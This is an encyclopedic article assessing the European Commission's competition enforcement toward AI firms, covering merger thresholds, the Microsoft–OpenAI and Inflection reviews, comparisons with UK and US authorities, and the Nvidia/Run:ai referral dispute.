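# Assessments and criticism of the European Commission's competition enforcement in AI

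## The Commission's powers over AI firms, and who judges their use

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, enforces EU competition law through its Directate-General for Competition, known as DG Competition. It can block mergers, fine companies that abuse market power and order them to change their conduct, all subject to review by the EU courts. Since 2023 it has applied these powers to artificial intelligence, examining large technology firms' investments in AI developers, hiring of start-ups' staff and takeovers, and the terms on which AI services reach users. Consumer and civil society groups have mostly found the results slow or timid. Technology industry bodies, and some lawyers and scholars, have praised the Commission's restraint or accused it of going too far.

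Much of the dispute is about the Commission's powers. Merger control lets it review certain deals before they go through. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules in advance for large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". DG Competition enforces the DMA jointly with DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy.

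### Merger control

The governing law is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the EU Merger Regulation. It applies only to a "concentration", a lasting change of control over a business. Control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence", the power to determine a firm's strategic behaviour. Buyers usually gain control through shares, but the regulation also covers control gained through assets, contracts "or any other means". A buyer can have control without using that influence.

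This definition matters for AI partnerships, in which a large technology firm gives a developer money, computing power or distribution without buying it outright. A contract that gave the investor decisive influence over the developer's board would count as a concentration, but even a multi-billion-euro stake would not count without such influence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority applies a lower test, "material influence", which requires only the power to affect a firm's policy materially. A partnership can therefore fall under UK merger law but not EU merger law.

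A concentration must also be large enough. The Commission has jurisdiction if the deal satisfies every condition in either column:

| Turnover | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, all the firms combined | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
| EU-wide, each of at least two firms | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| All the firms combined, in each of at least three member states | no condition | over €100 million |
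| Each of at least two firms, in each of at least three of those states | no condition | over €25 million |

A deal meets neither test if each firm earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The European Commission's guide for companies, *Mergers procedures*, still lists these figures.

The thresholds depend on turnover, meaning sales in the preceding financial year, not on the price of the deal. A technology giant could pay billions for a developer with €20 million of European sales without having to notify the Commission. If a buyer acquires only part of a business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. The legal scholar Anna Tzanaki writes in *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control* that the thresholds form an "almost impermeable barrier" to reviewing deals for small targets.

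Firms whose deal qualifies for review must notify the Commission and wait for its decision. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and, if concerns remain, another 90, which it can extend, for an in-depth one. It must prohibit a deal that would "significantly impede effective competition", unless the firms offer changes that remove the problem, and must clear any other. It settles more than 90% of cases in the first review, generally without asking for changes. On 7 December 2026 it announced new guidelines for assessing deals, which apply to those notified from 1 January 2027. *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes them as the Commission's first guidance on takeovers meant to shut down a product that a rival is developing. Such guidelines affect how the Commission judges a deal, but they cannot widen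 the set of deals it may review.

Member states normally review smaller deals, but Article 22 of the regulation lets a state refer one to the Commission. The deal must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition in the state making the request. The state must make its request within 15 working days of the national notification or, if its law requires none, of the day the deal became known to it. Other states then have 15 working days to join, and the Commission has ten more to decide. If the Commission does nothing, the law treats the request as accepted. It has rejected fewer than 8% of such requests, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). Article 22 relaxes only the size condition, so states cannot refer a partnership that confers no control, because it is not a concentration.

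In early 2021 the Commission announced that a state could refer a deal even if its own authority had no power to review it. Tzanaki calls this a "repurposing" of Article 22 to reach deals below national thresholds. The first test was the gene-sequencing company Illumina's takeover of Grail, which develops cancer tests. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from authorities that had no power to review the deal under their own law.

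The judgment made national call-in powers more important. These powers, which several member states have, let an authority demand notification of a merger below its usual thresholds. Italy called in Nvidia's takeover of Run:ai, an AI start-up, and referred it to the Commission. The issue in Nvidia's court challenge is whether a call-in gives a state enough power over a deal to refer it.

### Article 102 and the Digital Markets Act

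Article 102 concerns conduct, so the Commission must show that a firm has abused a dominant position in a defined market. Dominance alone is lawful. A case usually begins with a complaint or the Commission's own suspicions. Officials send questions to the firm and its rivals, and may inspect premises. If the evidence seems to justify a full case, the Commission opens formal proceedings, which do not imply a finding of guilt. It later sets out any charges in a statement of objections. The firm can then see the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The Commission may end the case by dropping it, by making the firm's own promises binding, or by finding an infringement, in which case it orders changes and can fine the firm up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

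Antitrust investigations, unlike merger reviews, have no statutory deadlines. The European consumer organisation BEUC puts their average length at 4.5 years. BEUC's *Bringing antitrust enforcement to the next level* (2025) cites the Google Shopping case, about the display of Google's own price-comparison service, as one that took longer. The Commission opened proceedings in November 2010 and decided in June 2017, and the General Court largely upheld the decision in November 2021. BEUC counts this as nearly 11 years, but the last four were spent in court, and an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so the wait for enforcement was closer to seven. Court review can last even longer. In July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a 2018 decision over Google's Android licences and a fine of €4.1 billion, as Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reported.

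In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, which are temporary instructions to a firm while the investigation continues. It needs a *prima facie* (at first sight) finding of infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. It has rarely tried to use this power, and its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in nearly 20 years, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025). In a call for evidence on reforming the antitrust rules, the European Commission (2025) said that the procedure makes interim measures impossible in cases of "extreme" urgency.

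National authorities have used the tool more than the Commission has. BEUC counts 95 interim decisions by 16 of them between May 2004 and June 2024, including 20 in France, 18 in Belgium and 14 in Italy. Twelve authorities apply a less strict test than the Commission's. In Poland and Portugal, for instance, the harm need only be difficult to repair. BEUC wants the EU to relax its test. Its figures are fair evidence that an easier test leads to more orders, but they don't show how many of those orders were right. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, opposes the change because an early order may stop beneficial conduct before anyone has proved an infringement. MLex's *Revising keystone antitrust law gets ‘broad support,’ EU Commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission's consultation produced mixed views on the question. The Commission had expected to adopt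 reforms in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*, but no proposal appears to have come out by early December.

Under the DMA, the Commission does not have to prove dominance or define a market each time, because the duties attach to a gatekeeper's designated "core platform services", such as a search engine or an operating system. An AI product can come under the DMA if it itself qualifies as such a service, or if a gatekeeper builds it into a service that the Commission has already designated. An AI developer that is not a gatekeeper has no duties under the DMA, even if its chatbot is successful.

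### Two kinds of error

An enforcer can allow a harmful deal, which economists call a false negative, or block a harmless one, which they call a false positive. Suppose that a deal has probability *p* of being harmful, that a false negative does society *M* in harm, and that a false positive does *B*. Blocking the deal does less expected harm than allowing it when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *B*/(*M* + *B*). Two people who agree on every fact about a deal can therefore disagree about whether to block it. Someone who thinks a false negative is four times as harmful as a false positive should block any deal with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, while someone who thinks the reverse should block only those above 80%.

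Critics of the Commission argue that *M* is high because digital markets tend to tip towards one firm, and because it is hard to separate a start-up from a company that has absorbed its staff and technology. Defenders argue that *B* is high because start-ups need large investors and founders need the prospect of a sale. They add that, in a fast-moving field, new entrants may correct an enforcer's mistaken decision not to act. The same argument applies to conduct cases, where the false positive is an order against a harmless practice.

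Several reform proposals would in effect move the threshold for prohibiting a deal. Eight groups asked the Commission in a joint submission for a legal presumption against acquisitions by dominant firms such as gatekeepers, as reported in Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators to Address* the concentration of AI. The burden of proof, which the present regulation places on the Commission, would shift to the buyer. The buyer would have to prove its deal harmless, so doubtful deals that are now cleared would be prohibited.

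### The critics and the defenders

BEUC represents more than 40 national consumer organisations from over 30 countries. It has called antitrust enforcement slow, although it receives part of its funding from the EU. The Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, made its submission with ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, and six other organisations. They blamed "decades of underenforcement" for the power of a few firms over AI. Most of the signatories sell no products, but one, the Mozilla Foundation, owns the maker of the Firefox browser and so competes with some of the companies it criticises.

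Rival AI firms and publishers have more direct stakes. A chatbot developer may need access to a platform to reach users, as in the dispute behind the Commission's WhatsApp order. A publisher may want payment for its articles or the return of readers lost to AI summaries. These firms often supply the best evidence of how a practice works, but they also stand to gain from the remedy they ask for.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress are on the other side. The CCIA's members have included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The Chamber of Progress started in 2021 with money from Amazon, Google, Facebook and other technology companies, and calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition". *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) calls the group a US tech industry lobby and reports that it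 has joined the Run:ai case on Nvidia's side, against the Commission and nine countries that support the Commission.

Law firms write much of the public commentary on EU competition law, and most of their clients are companies under review. Cleary Gottlieb, for example, has represented Google in its EU antitrust litigation. Academics are harder to categorize, and the same scholar may argue that the thresholds are too high and that the Commission's attempts to get around them are improper.

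These interests matter more for forecasts than for legal arguments. Anyone can check an argument about the wording of Article 22 against the text and the court judgments, whoever paid for it, but a forecast that intervention will drive away investment, or that inaction will entrench a monopoly, depends far more on the forecaster's judgment.

### The 2024 policy brief

The Commission's enforcement can also be judged against an analysis by its own staff. In September 2024, three DG Competition officials published *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, which sets out where competition in generative AI might fail (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024). They drew on a workshop, interviews, the department's own inquiries and about 120 responses to a public call. The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, so critics who treat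 it as a set of promises overstate its status. It is still the fullest account of the department's knowledge and concerns at the time.

The officials identified data, specialised chips, computing infrastructure, cloud capacity and skilled staff as the inputs most likely to hold newcomers back. Licences for high-quality data cost too much for start-ups without rich backers. The wait for Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen from nearly 12 months at the end of 2023 to three or four months, but one chip still cost up to $40,000 and a developer needed thousands. Respondents reported few contracts barring engineers from joining a competitor, but a general shortage of experts. The officials thought the shortage could encourage acqui-hires, in which a large firm recruits a start-up's key staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the company.

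From this Kowalski and colleagues derived five risks:

- large firms could deny rivals the key inputs, or reserve them for a favoured partner;
- they could use a strong AI model to distort the markets for applications, for example by tying it to a search engine;
- competitors could soften their rivalry or exchange sensitive information through agreements with one another;
- integrated firms could set prices that squeeze the margins of companies that both buy from them and compete with them;
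- buyers could acquire young rivals in order to eliminate them.

The officials also gave reasons for restraint. Partnerships without exclusive rights can help competition by giving small developers computing power and customers, and open-source models lower the barriers to entry. The officials were also unsure how much a large user base would help an AI firm attract more users. This effect is one of the main reasons that missing a case would be harmful.

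They proposed no new powers. They said acqui-hires might fall under merger control or antitrust law depending on the facts, and that the department would keep reassessing which AI services the DMA covered. They also recommended looking at ecosystems of connected products, citing the Commission's 2023 decision to block the travel company Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, reports that the General Court upheld the prohibition in September 2026 and accepted that even a tiny gain in market share can be unlawful if it helps keep a weak market as it is. An appeal was still open when he wrote.

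DG Competition was already asking whether Google's agreements with Samsung and other manufacturers to pre-install its small Gemini Nano model shut out competing models. It had concluded that Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up Inflection's staff, together with a licence, amounted to a concentration. It was also examining the large partnerships under both merger and antitrust law, and had taken the preliminary view that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

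## Partnerships, 2023 to 2025: was the control test too narrow?

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019, and had put in about $13 billion by the end of 2023. Contracts made it OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology. The Commission concluded that the investment and contracts did not give Microsoft decisive influence over OpenAI. Much of the criticism of the Commission's record on AI partnerships stems from that conclusion.

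### The Commission's review

Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, announced the review in January 2024, as Confino (2024) reported in *The European bureaucrat who sends a chill through Big Tech just said*. A new investment agreement in January 2023 and a leadership crisis that November had prompted it. The crisis began when the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired him two days later and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to resign. Within a week OpenAI had reinstated him and announced a largely new board, and Microsoft soon gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

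Vestager said in a speech on 28 June 2024, republished in full by IEU Monitoring (2024), that after a "thorough review" the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. She did not set out the evidence. The September 2024 policy brief by DG Competition officials described the same conclusion as preliminary.

The Commission then turned from merger law to antitrust law. It had sent formal information requests to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok in March 2024, and Vestager announced that it would follow up on whether exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI harmed competitors. A Microsoft spokesman welcomed the finding on control and offered to answer further questions, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

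Vestager also announced the questions about Google's Gemini Nano arrangement with Samsung. Merger control could not have covered this arrangement, because neither company was gaining influence over the other. Both antitrust inquiries were still under way when the September brief appeared.

### The charge of timidity

Ten organisations set out the case against Microsoft in ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), dated 30 January. Seven of them were also among the eight groups that signed the March 2024 submission published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group. BEUC did not sign either submission.

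They argued first that a large firm can influence a start-up without owning it. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories pointed out that an exclusive cloud provider can keep its rivals from doing business with the developer, and that a board observer can see confidential plans. They read the Altman affair as proof that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings". The March signatories added that a start-up may lose its funding and computing power if it competes too hard against its backer, and that the backer has little reason to undermine its own investment.

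The two submissions disagree about whether EU merger law covers this kind of influence. The January signatories said that the evidence "strongly" suggested Microsoft had decisive influence, so the Commission could act under the existing law. The AI Now Institute and others, writing in March, said it was unclear whether such deals counted as mergers. They argued that the control test set a high bar, typically majority ownership, and asked the Commission to change the test or its interpretation. If the January view is right, the Commission misapplied the law, but if the March view is right, it may have applied the law correctly and the complaint is about the regulation itself.

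The March submission overstates how much ownership the test requires, since contracts alone can confer control. But it is right in its main point that a minority stake can weaken competition without giving the investor control. Germany, Austria, the UK and the US can review some stakes of this kind.

However, a lower control test would not have been enough. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found in 2023 that Microsoft had held material competitive influence over OpenAI since 2019. ARTICLE 19 and the other groups reported that the authority still could not require notification because the deal did not meet a threshold based on transaction value. The EU's turnover thresholds would have been a similar obstacle. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so its EU sales that year were almost certainly too low to meet even the alternative test. Even if the Commission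 had found control, it would probably have needed a member state to refer the case under Article 22.

The final criticism is that the Commission should have used its other powers. The January signatories cited Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits anti-competitive agreements between independent firms. They argued that if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, the partnership was a concentration under EU merger law, and if it did not, the two were separate firms whose agreements had to comply with Article 101. This is a good legal argument, and the Commission's move to antitrust questions was broadly consistent with it. The Commission therefore made some use of these powers, although a request for information does not oblige anyone to change a contract.

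### What the UK investigation found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same relationship for 15 months and published its reasoning. Its decision is the best public test of both the critics' account and the Commission's conclusion. UK law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from *de facto* control, which is the ability to determine that policy, and can treat a move from influence to control as a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records Microsoft's acknowledgement that it had held material influence since 2019. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained control.

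The critics were largely right about influence. Microsoft's hold over computing power had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead. The CMA's published decision omits Microsoft's response, so it does not establish that Microsoft stopped the project. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence. In September 2024 it made a further submission on Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, most of which the CMA has redacted.

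Internal documents suggest that Microsoft influenced the events around Altman's dismissal but did not direct them. The board dismissed him for reasons unconnected with the partnership and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board afterwards, and Altman consulted it only indirectly about the new directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but OpenAI's executives and staff organised the petition for his return. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events.

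The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, found other sources of computing power and pursued deals that did not suit Microsoft. The finding supports the Commission's conclusion, with two qualifications.

The Commission's guidance on jurisdiction treats a right to veto strategic decisions, such as the budget or the business plan, as a possible form of control, whereas the CMA's test for *de facto* control requires more than a veto. This difference may not have changed the result, because Microsoft's formal vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. Its consent rights over OpenAI's commercial activities are harder to judge because the CMA redacted them.

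The more serious qualification is that the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft announced those changes in January 2025, seven months after Vestager's speech. The Commission had reached its conclusion while Microsoft was still the exclusive supplier, so the UK decision makes that conclusion plausible but does not confirm it.

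### The case for restraint

In the Commission's defence, it could not legally review the partnership as a merger after finding no control. Vestager also said that the Commission considered these deals "generally" pro-competitive because they gave small developers the resources to build AI systems.

CCIA (2024), whose members have included Amazon, made the same defence in the UK when it opposed a review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It argued that the two companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, where the CMA had identified more than 300 competitors. It said a combined share of 25%, one of the UK's thresholds for review, was implausible.

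The CMA later found no basis for a 25% share, so the legal prediction was correct. But the figure of 300 is weak evidence of competition, because it gives a small model the same weight as a leading one and does not show how many developers can afford to build the next generation. In its review of Google's investment in Anthropic, the CMA noted that the two companies offered two of the world's leading models and that OpenAI's models were widely considered the best available.

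The funding argument is better supported. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market sooner. That is an argument for investment, but the Commission's remaining questions were about exclusivity. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and its agreements with Anthropic for computing power, distribution and licensing were all non-exclusive. So were Google's agreements to supply Anthropic with computing power and distribute its models. A developer could evidently raise billions without giving one cloud company the exclusive rights Microsoft had obtained from OpenAI.

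Defenders also warn that a looser test would cover harmless deals. They usually cite Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. Microsoft bought €15 million of a €120 million convertible bond issue, and its bonds would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Mistral agreed to buy some computing power from Microsoft and to offer its models on Microsoft's cloud.

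The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that these contracts did not make Mistral so dependent that Microsoft could materially influence its policy. Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing power, had no board seat or special veto, and could not stop Mistral from selling through others. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the grounds for suspicion "threadbare at best" and said the test was vague enough to cast doubt on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer.

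The criticism is partly fair, because the CMA set no figure for how much dependence is too much. But it decided to take no action less than three months after the deal was announced. The episode shows that a lower test creates uncertainty for small deals, but not that it discouraged investment. Amazon completed its $4 billion investment in Anthropic while the same UK rules applied.

### Three authorities compared

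In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order five companies to provide information about their partnerships. It could do this without deciding whether any of the partnerships was a merger.

| Deal | Authority | Test | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission | Lasting control | Not acquired (June 2024) | Ended merger review, asked antitrust questions about exclusivity |
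| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA | Move from material influence to *de facto* control | High material influence, no control (March 2025) | None, no jurisdiction |
| Microsoft–Mistral | CMA | Material influence | Not acquired (May 2024) | None, no jurisdiction |
| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA | Material influence, plus UK turnover or share of supply | Too small on both measures, influence left undecided (September 2024) | None, no jurisdiction |
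| Google–Anthropic | CMA | Material influence | Not acquired (November 2024) | None, no jurisdiction |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic, Google–Anthropic | FTC | None, a fact-finding study | Described the terms, took no view on legality (January 2025) | Published a staff report |

The UK's lower test did not lead to a review of the competitive effects of any of these four partnerships. In the Mistral and Google deals, this was because the investor lacked material influence. An investor without material influence also lacks decisive influence, so both deals would almost certainly have fallen outside EU merger law as well.

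The CMA decided the Amazon case on size, so it did not have to rule on whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold and that the companies' combined share of supply was also too small.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI met the lower test, but by the time the CMA opened its case in December 2023, it could no longer act on the original acquisition. UK law normally allows four months from the deal or from the date when its material facts become public. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when the sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing in February 2023, but the CMA again decided not to investigate because it thought the level of influence had not changed since 2019.

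This weakens the argument that the EU's choice of test explains its inaction. An EU law with the UK's test, deadline and size conditions would probably have produced the same result. Reform would also have to let authorities return to a deal when the start-up becomes important, which would leave investors uncertain for years.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) contains evidence from company documents that neither European authority published. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. Anthropic, for example, had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, according to press reports that FTC staff cited. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model before offering it on its partner's cloud.

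The FTC staff's evidence supports both the fear that partnerships reduce competition and the hope that they create new competitors. The January signatories had asked the Commission to investigate whether Microsoft was neglecting its own AI development because it could rely on OpenAI's. The staff found that executives at one cloud company, which they did not name, had agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a partner. But at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a step towards building competitive models of its own.

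The staff wrote that their report was not a legal or economic analysis of the partnerships. Lina Khan, then chair of the agency, put the dangers more strongly in the FTC press release, saying that partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the facts but dissented from the section on possible future harms. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not justify broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection to the predictions is fair, but it does not weaken the evidence about contract terms.

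### Did scrutiny change the deals?

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, less than two weeks after Vestager's speech. Reuters reported, in a headline cited by FTC staff, that it did so "to stave off antitrust scrutiny". This is the clearest sign that the inquiries had an effect, but all three authorities were looking at the partnership by then, so the move can't be credited to any one of them alone. Giving up the seat probably changed little in practice, because the observer had no vote and OpenAI planned to keep Microsoft informed through regular meetings.

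The larger change came in January 2025, when Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity became a right of first refusal, meaning OpenAI had to offer it the business first. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, which made possible the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses use its models.

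The law firm Macfarlanes suggests in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* that the partnership may have changed partly in response to the UK investigation. The CMA linked the new computing arrangements to OpenAI's demand for capacity. Both explanations may be true, because Microsoft had a commercial reason to loosen the contract, and doing so also made a finding of control less likely.

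The relationship loosened again in October 2025, when the companies announced a restructuring. Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's new for-profit company and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These changes count against the prediction that Microsoft would keep OpenAI locked in. They also show that the partnership did not need exclusivity, which weakens the case for having tolerated it. The outcome does not show how many customers or competitors the exclusive terms had affected in the meantime.

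The UK inquiries also uncovered undisclosed rights. Google had held them under a side letter with Anthropic since October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The rights included one to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The companies signed a new version of the letter in August 2024, during the investigation. The published decision omits many of the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CMA's questions led to any concession.

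Campaigners were unhappy with the UK's result as well as the Commission's. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reported that critics of the OpenAI decision included Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a legal campaign group that had signed both 2024 submissions. The CMA had stressed that a lack of jurisdiction did not mean there were no competition concerns.

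In the US, Ferguson became FTC chair within days of his partial dissent. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the staff report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

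## Acqui-hires and small takeovers, 2024 to 2026: did the Commission do too little?

The Commission ended its merger review of Microsoft and OpenAI because it found no change of control. It found one in Microsoft's deal with another start-up, Inflection, but could not review that deal because Inflection had too little turnover. Most takeovers of young AI companies raise the same problem.

### Microsoft and Inflection

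On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the three founders of Inflection, a US company whose chatbot, Pi, offered advice and emotional support. Microsoft also offered jobs to most of Inflection's staff and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Inflection then moved into a different line of business.

In a statement of 18 September 2024, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. It therefore considered the deal a concentration, even though nobody had bought Inflection. The deal fell below the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July the Commission invited member states to refer the deal under Article 22, and seven did.

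The Court of Justice closed this route on 3 September, 16 days before the Commission's deadline for deciding on the requests. The case concerned Illumina's takeover of Grail, which had no turnover anywhere and so fell below every national threshold. The Commission had invited countries to refer that deal too, and France and five others did. The General Court approved this in 2022, describing Article 22 as part of a "corrective mechanism" for harmful deals that the thresholds miss. The Court of Justice disagreed. According to its *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review and by whom, and the thresholds give them that certainty. It ruled that the Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from authorities that could not review the deal themselves. All seven states withdrew their requests over Inflection.

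The Inflection case is poor evidence that the Commission was timid. The Commission classified an unusual deal as a merger and invited member states to refer it for review. It took four months to do so, but a faster invitation would have relied on the same reading of Article 22 and been open to the same challenge. A stronger criticism is that the Commission had relied on this disputed reading since 2021 instead of pressing lawmakers for a new threshold. That criticism still relies partly on hindsight, because the General Court had endorsed the reading.

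National call-in powers offered another possible route. *Catch me if you can*, by the law firm Weil, listed eight countries whose competition authorities had such powers by early 2025: Italy, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. None of these authorities appears to have used them on Inflection, perhaps because national deadlines had passed.

The UK and German authorities examined the same deal. The UK authority opened a merger inquiry in July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September without an in-depth investigation (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Germany's authority agreed with the Commission that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a takeover. The deal was worth more than €400 million, so German law could cover it even if the target had little turnover. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's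 chatbot, Pi, had too few German users (Bundeskartellamt, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024).

The Dutch authority, ACM, one of the seven that had asked for a review, feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it remained to be seen whether consumers would suffer, and asked for a call-in power.

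The UK clearance suggests that the lack of an EU review did little harm in this case. The clearance covered only UK markets, but Microsoft and Inflection offered much the same products across Europe. The greater harm was that other buyers could see how to acquire a start-up's people and technology without an EU review.

### Nvidia and Run:ai

Within weeks of the Illumina judgment, the Commission had another small AI deal to consider. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had agreed to pay about $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose "orchestration" software divides computing jobs among a customer's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, but Italy's competition authority called the deal in and asked the Commission on 30 September 2024 to take the case. The Commission accepted on 31 October, received Nvidia's notification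 on 15 November and cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December.

Nine civil society groups had asked for an in-depth investigation ten days earlier, in ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024). They put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 88% and described its CUDA programming software, which works only with Nvidia's chips, as a moat around that position. They feared that Run:ai would widen the moat in two ways:

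- Nvidia could withhold the software from customers using rival chips, including those made by AMD and Intel and those that Amazon, Google and Meta were developing for themselves.
- It could sell its chips, CUDA and Run:ai as a package that no rival could match. The cloud company CoreWeave already used all three.

Nvidia had promised to make Run:ai's software open source. The groups replied that an open-source licence can still forbid competing uses, and that a company can make its technology proprietary again once customers depend on it.

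The Commission agreed with part of this, finding that Nvidia was probably dominant in GPUs for data centres, according to its announcement in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. But it found that Run:ai did not have a significant position in orchestration software, and that users of other chips could buy a comparable product or write their own if Nvidia withheld Run:ai's. Nvidia also could not easily make its chips work badly with competing software, because customers already had widely used tools that kept the two compatible. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. The Commission's reasons did not depend on the open-source promise.

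These findings address the first fear well but the second only in part, because a company can bundle products through pricing without making anything incompatible, and the Commission's announcement does not discuss that possibility. The announcement also assesses the deal in terms of two products, whereas the groups were concerned about what Nvidia was building across many. The General Court's Booking judgment has since given the groups' approach some legal support.

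In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute predicted that the Commission would regret clearing Nvidia's takeover of Run:ai. Its researcher Claire Lavin called the decision a missed opportunity to address concentration in computing equipment. The institute's main evidence was that most of Europe's computing clusters already used Nvidia's chips, but blocking the takeover would not have reduced that dependence. To justify a prohibition, the Commission would have needed evidence that acquiring Run:ai in particular would make the dependence worse, and the institute's statement offered none that the Commission had not already considered. Nothing since the clearance appears to have proved the prediction right or wrong.

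### Nvidia's case against the review

Nvidia had won the clearance, but on 10 January 2025 it asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the case from Italy. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), Nvidia argues that Article 22 does not cover deals that an authority has called in under "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary" powers, and that Italy made its request too late.

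The first argument draws on the reasoning in Illumina. If companies are entitled to know in advance who will review a deal, a discretionary power gives them little certainty. *Nvidia/Run:ai referral*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, made this point before Nvidia sued. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition* raises the concern that companies may also respond to the uncertainty by notifying several authorities as a precaution.

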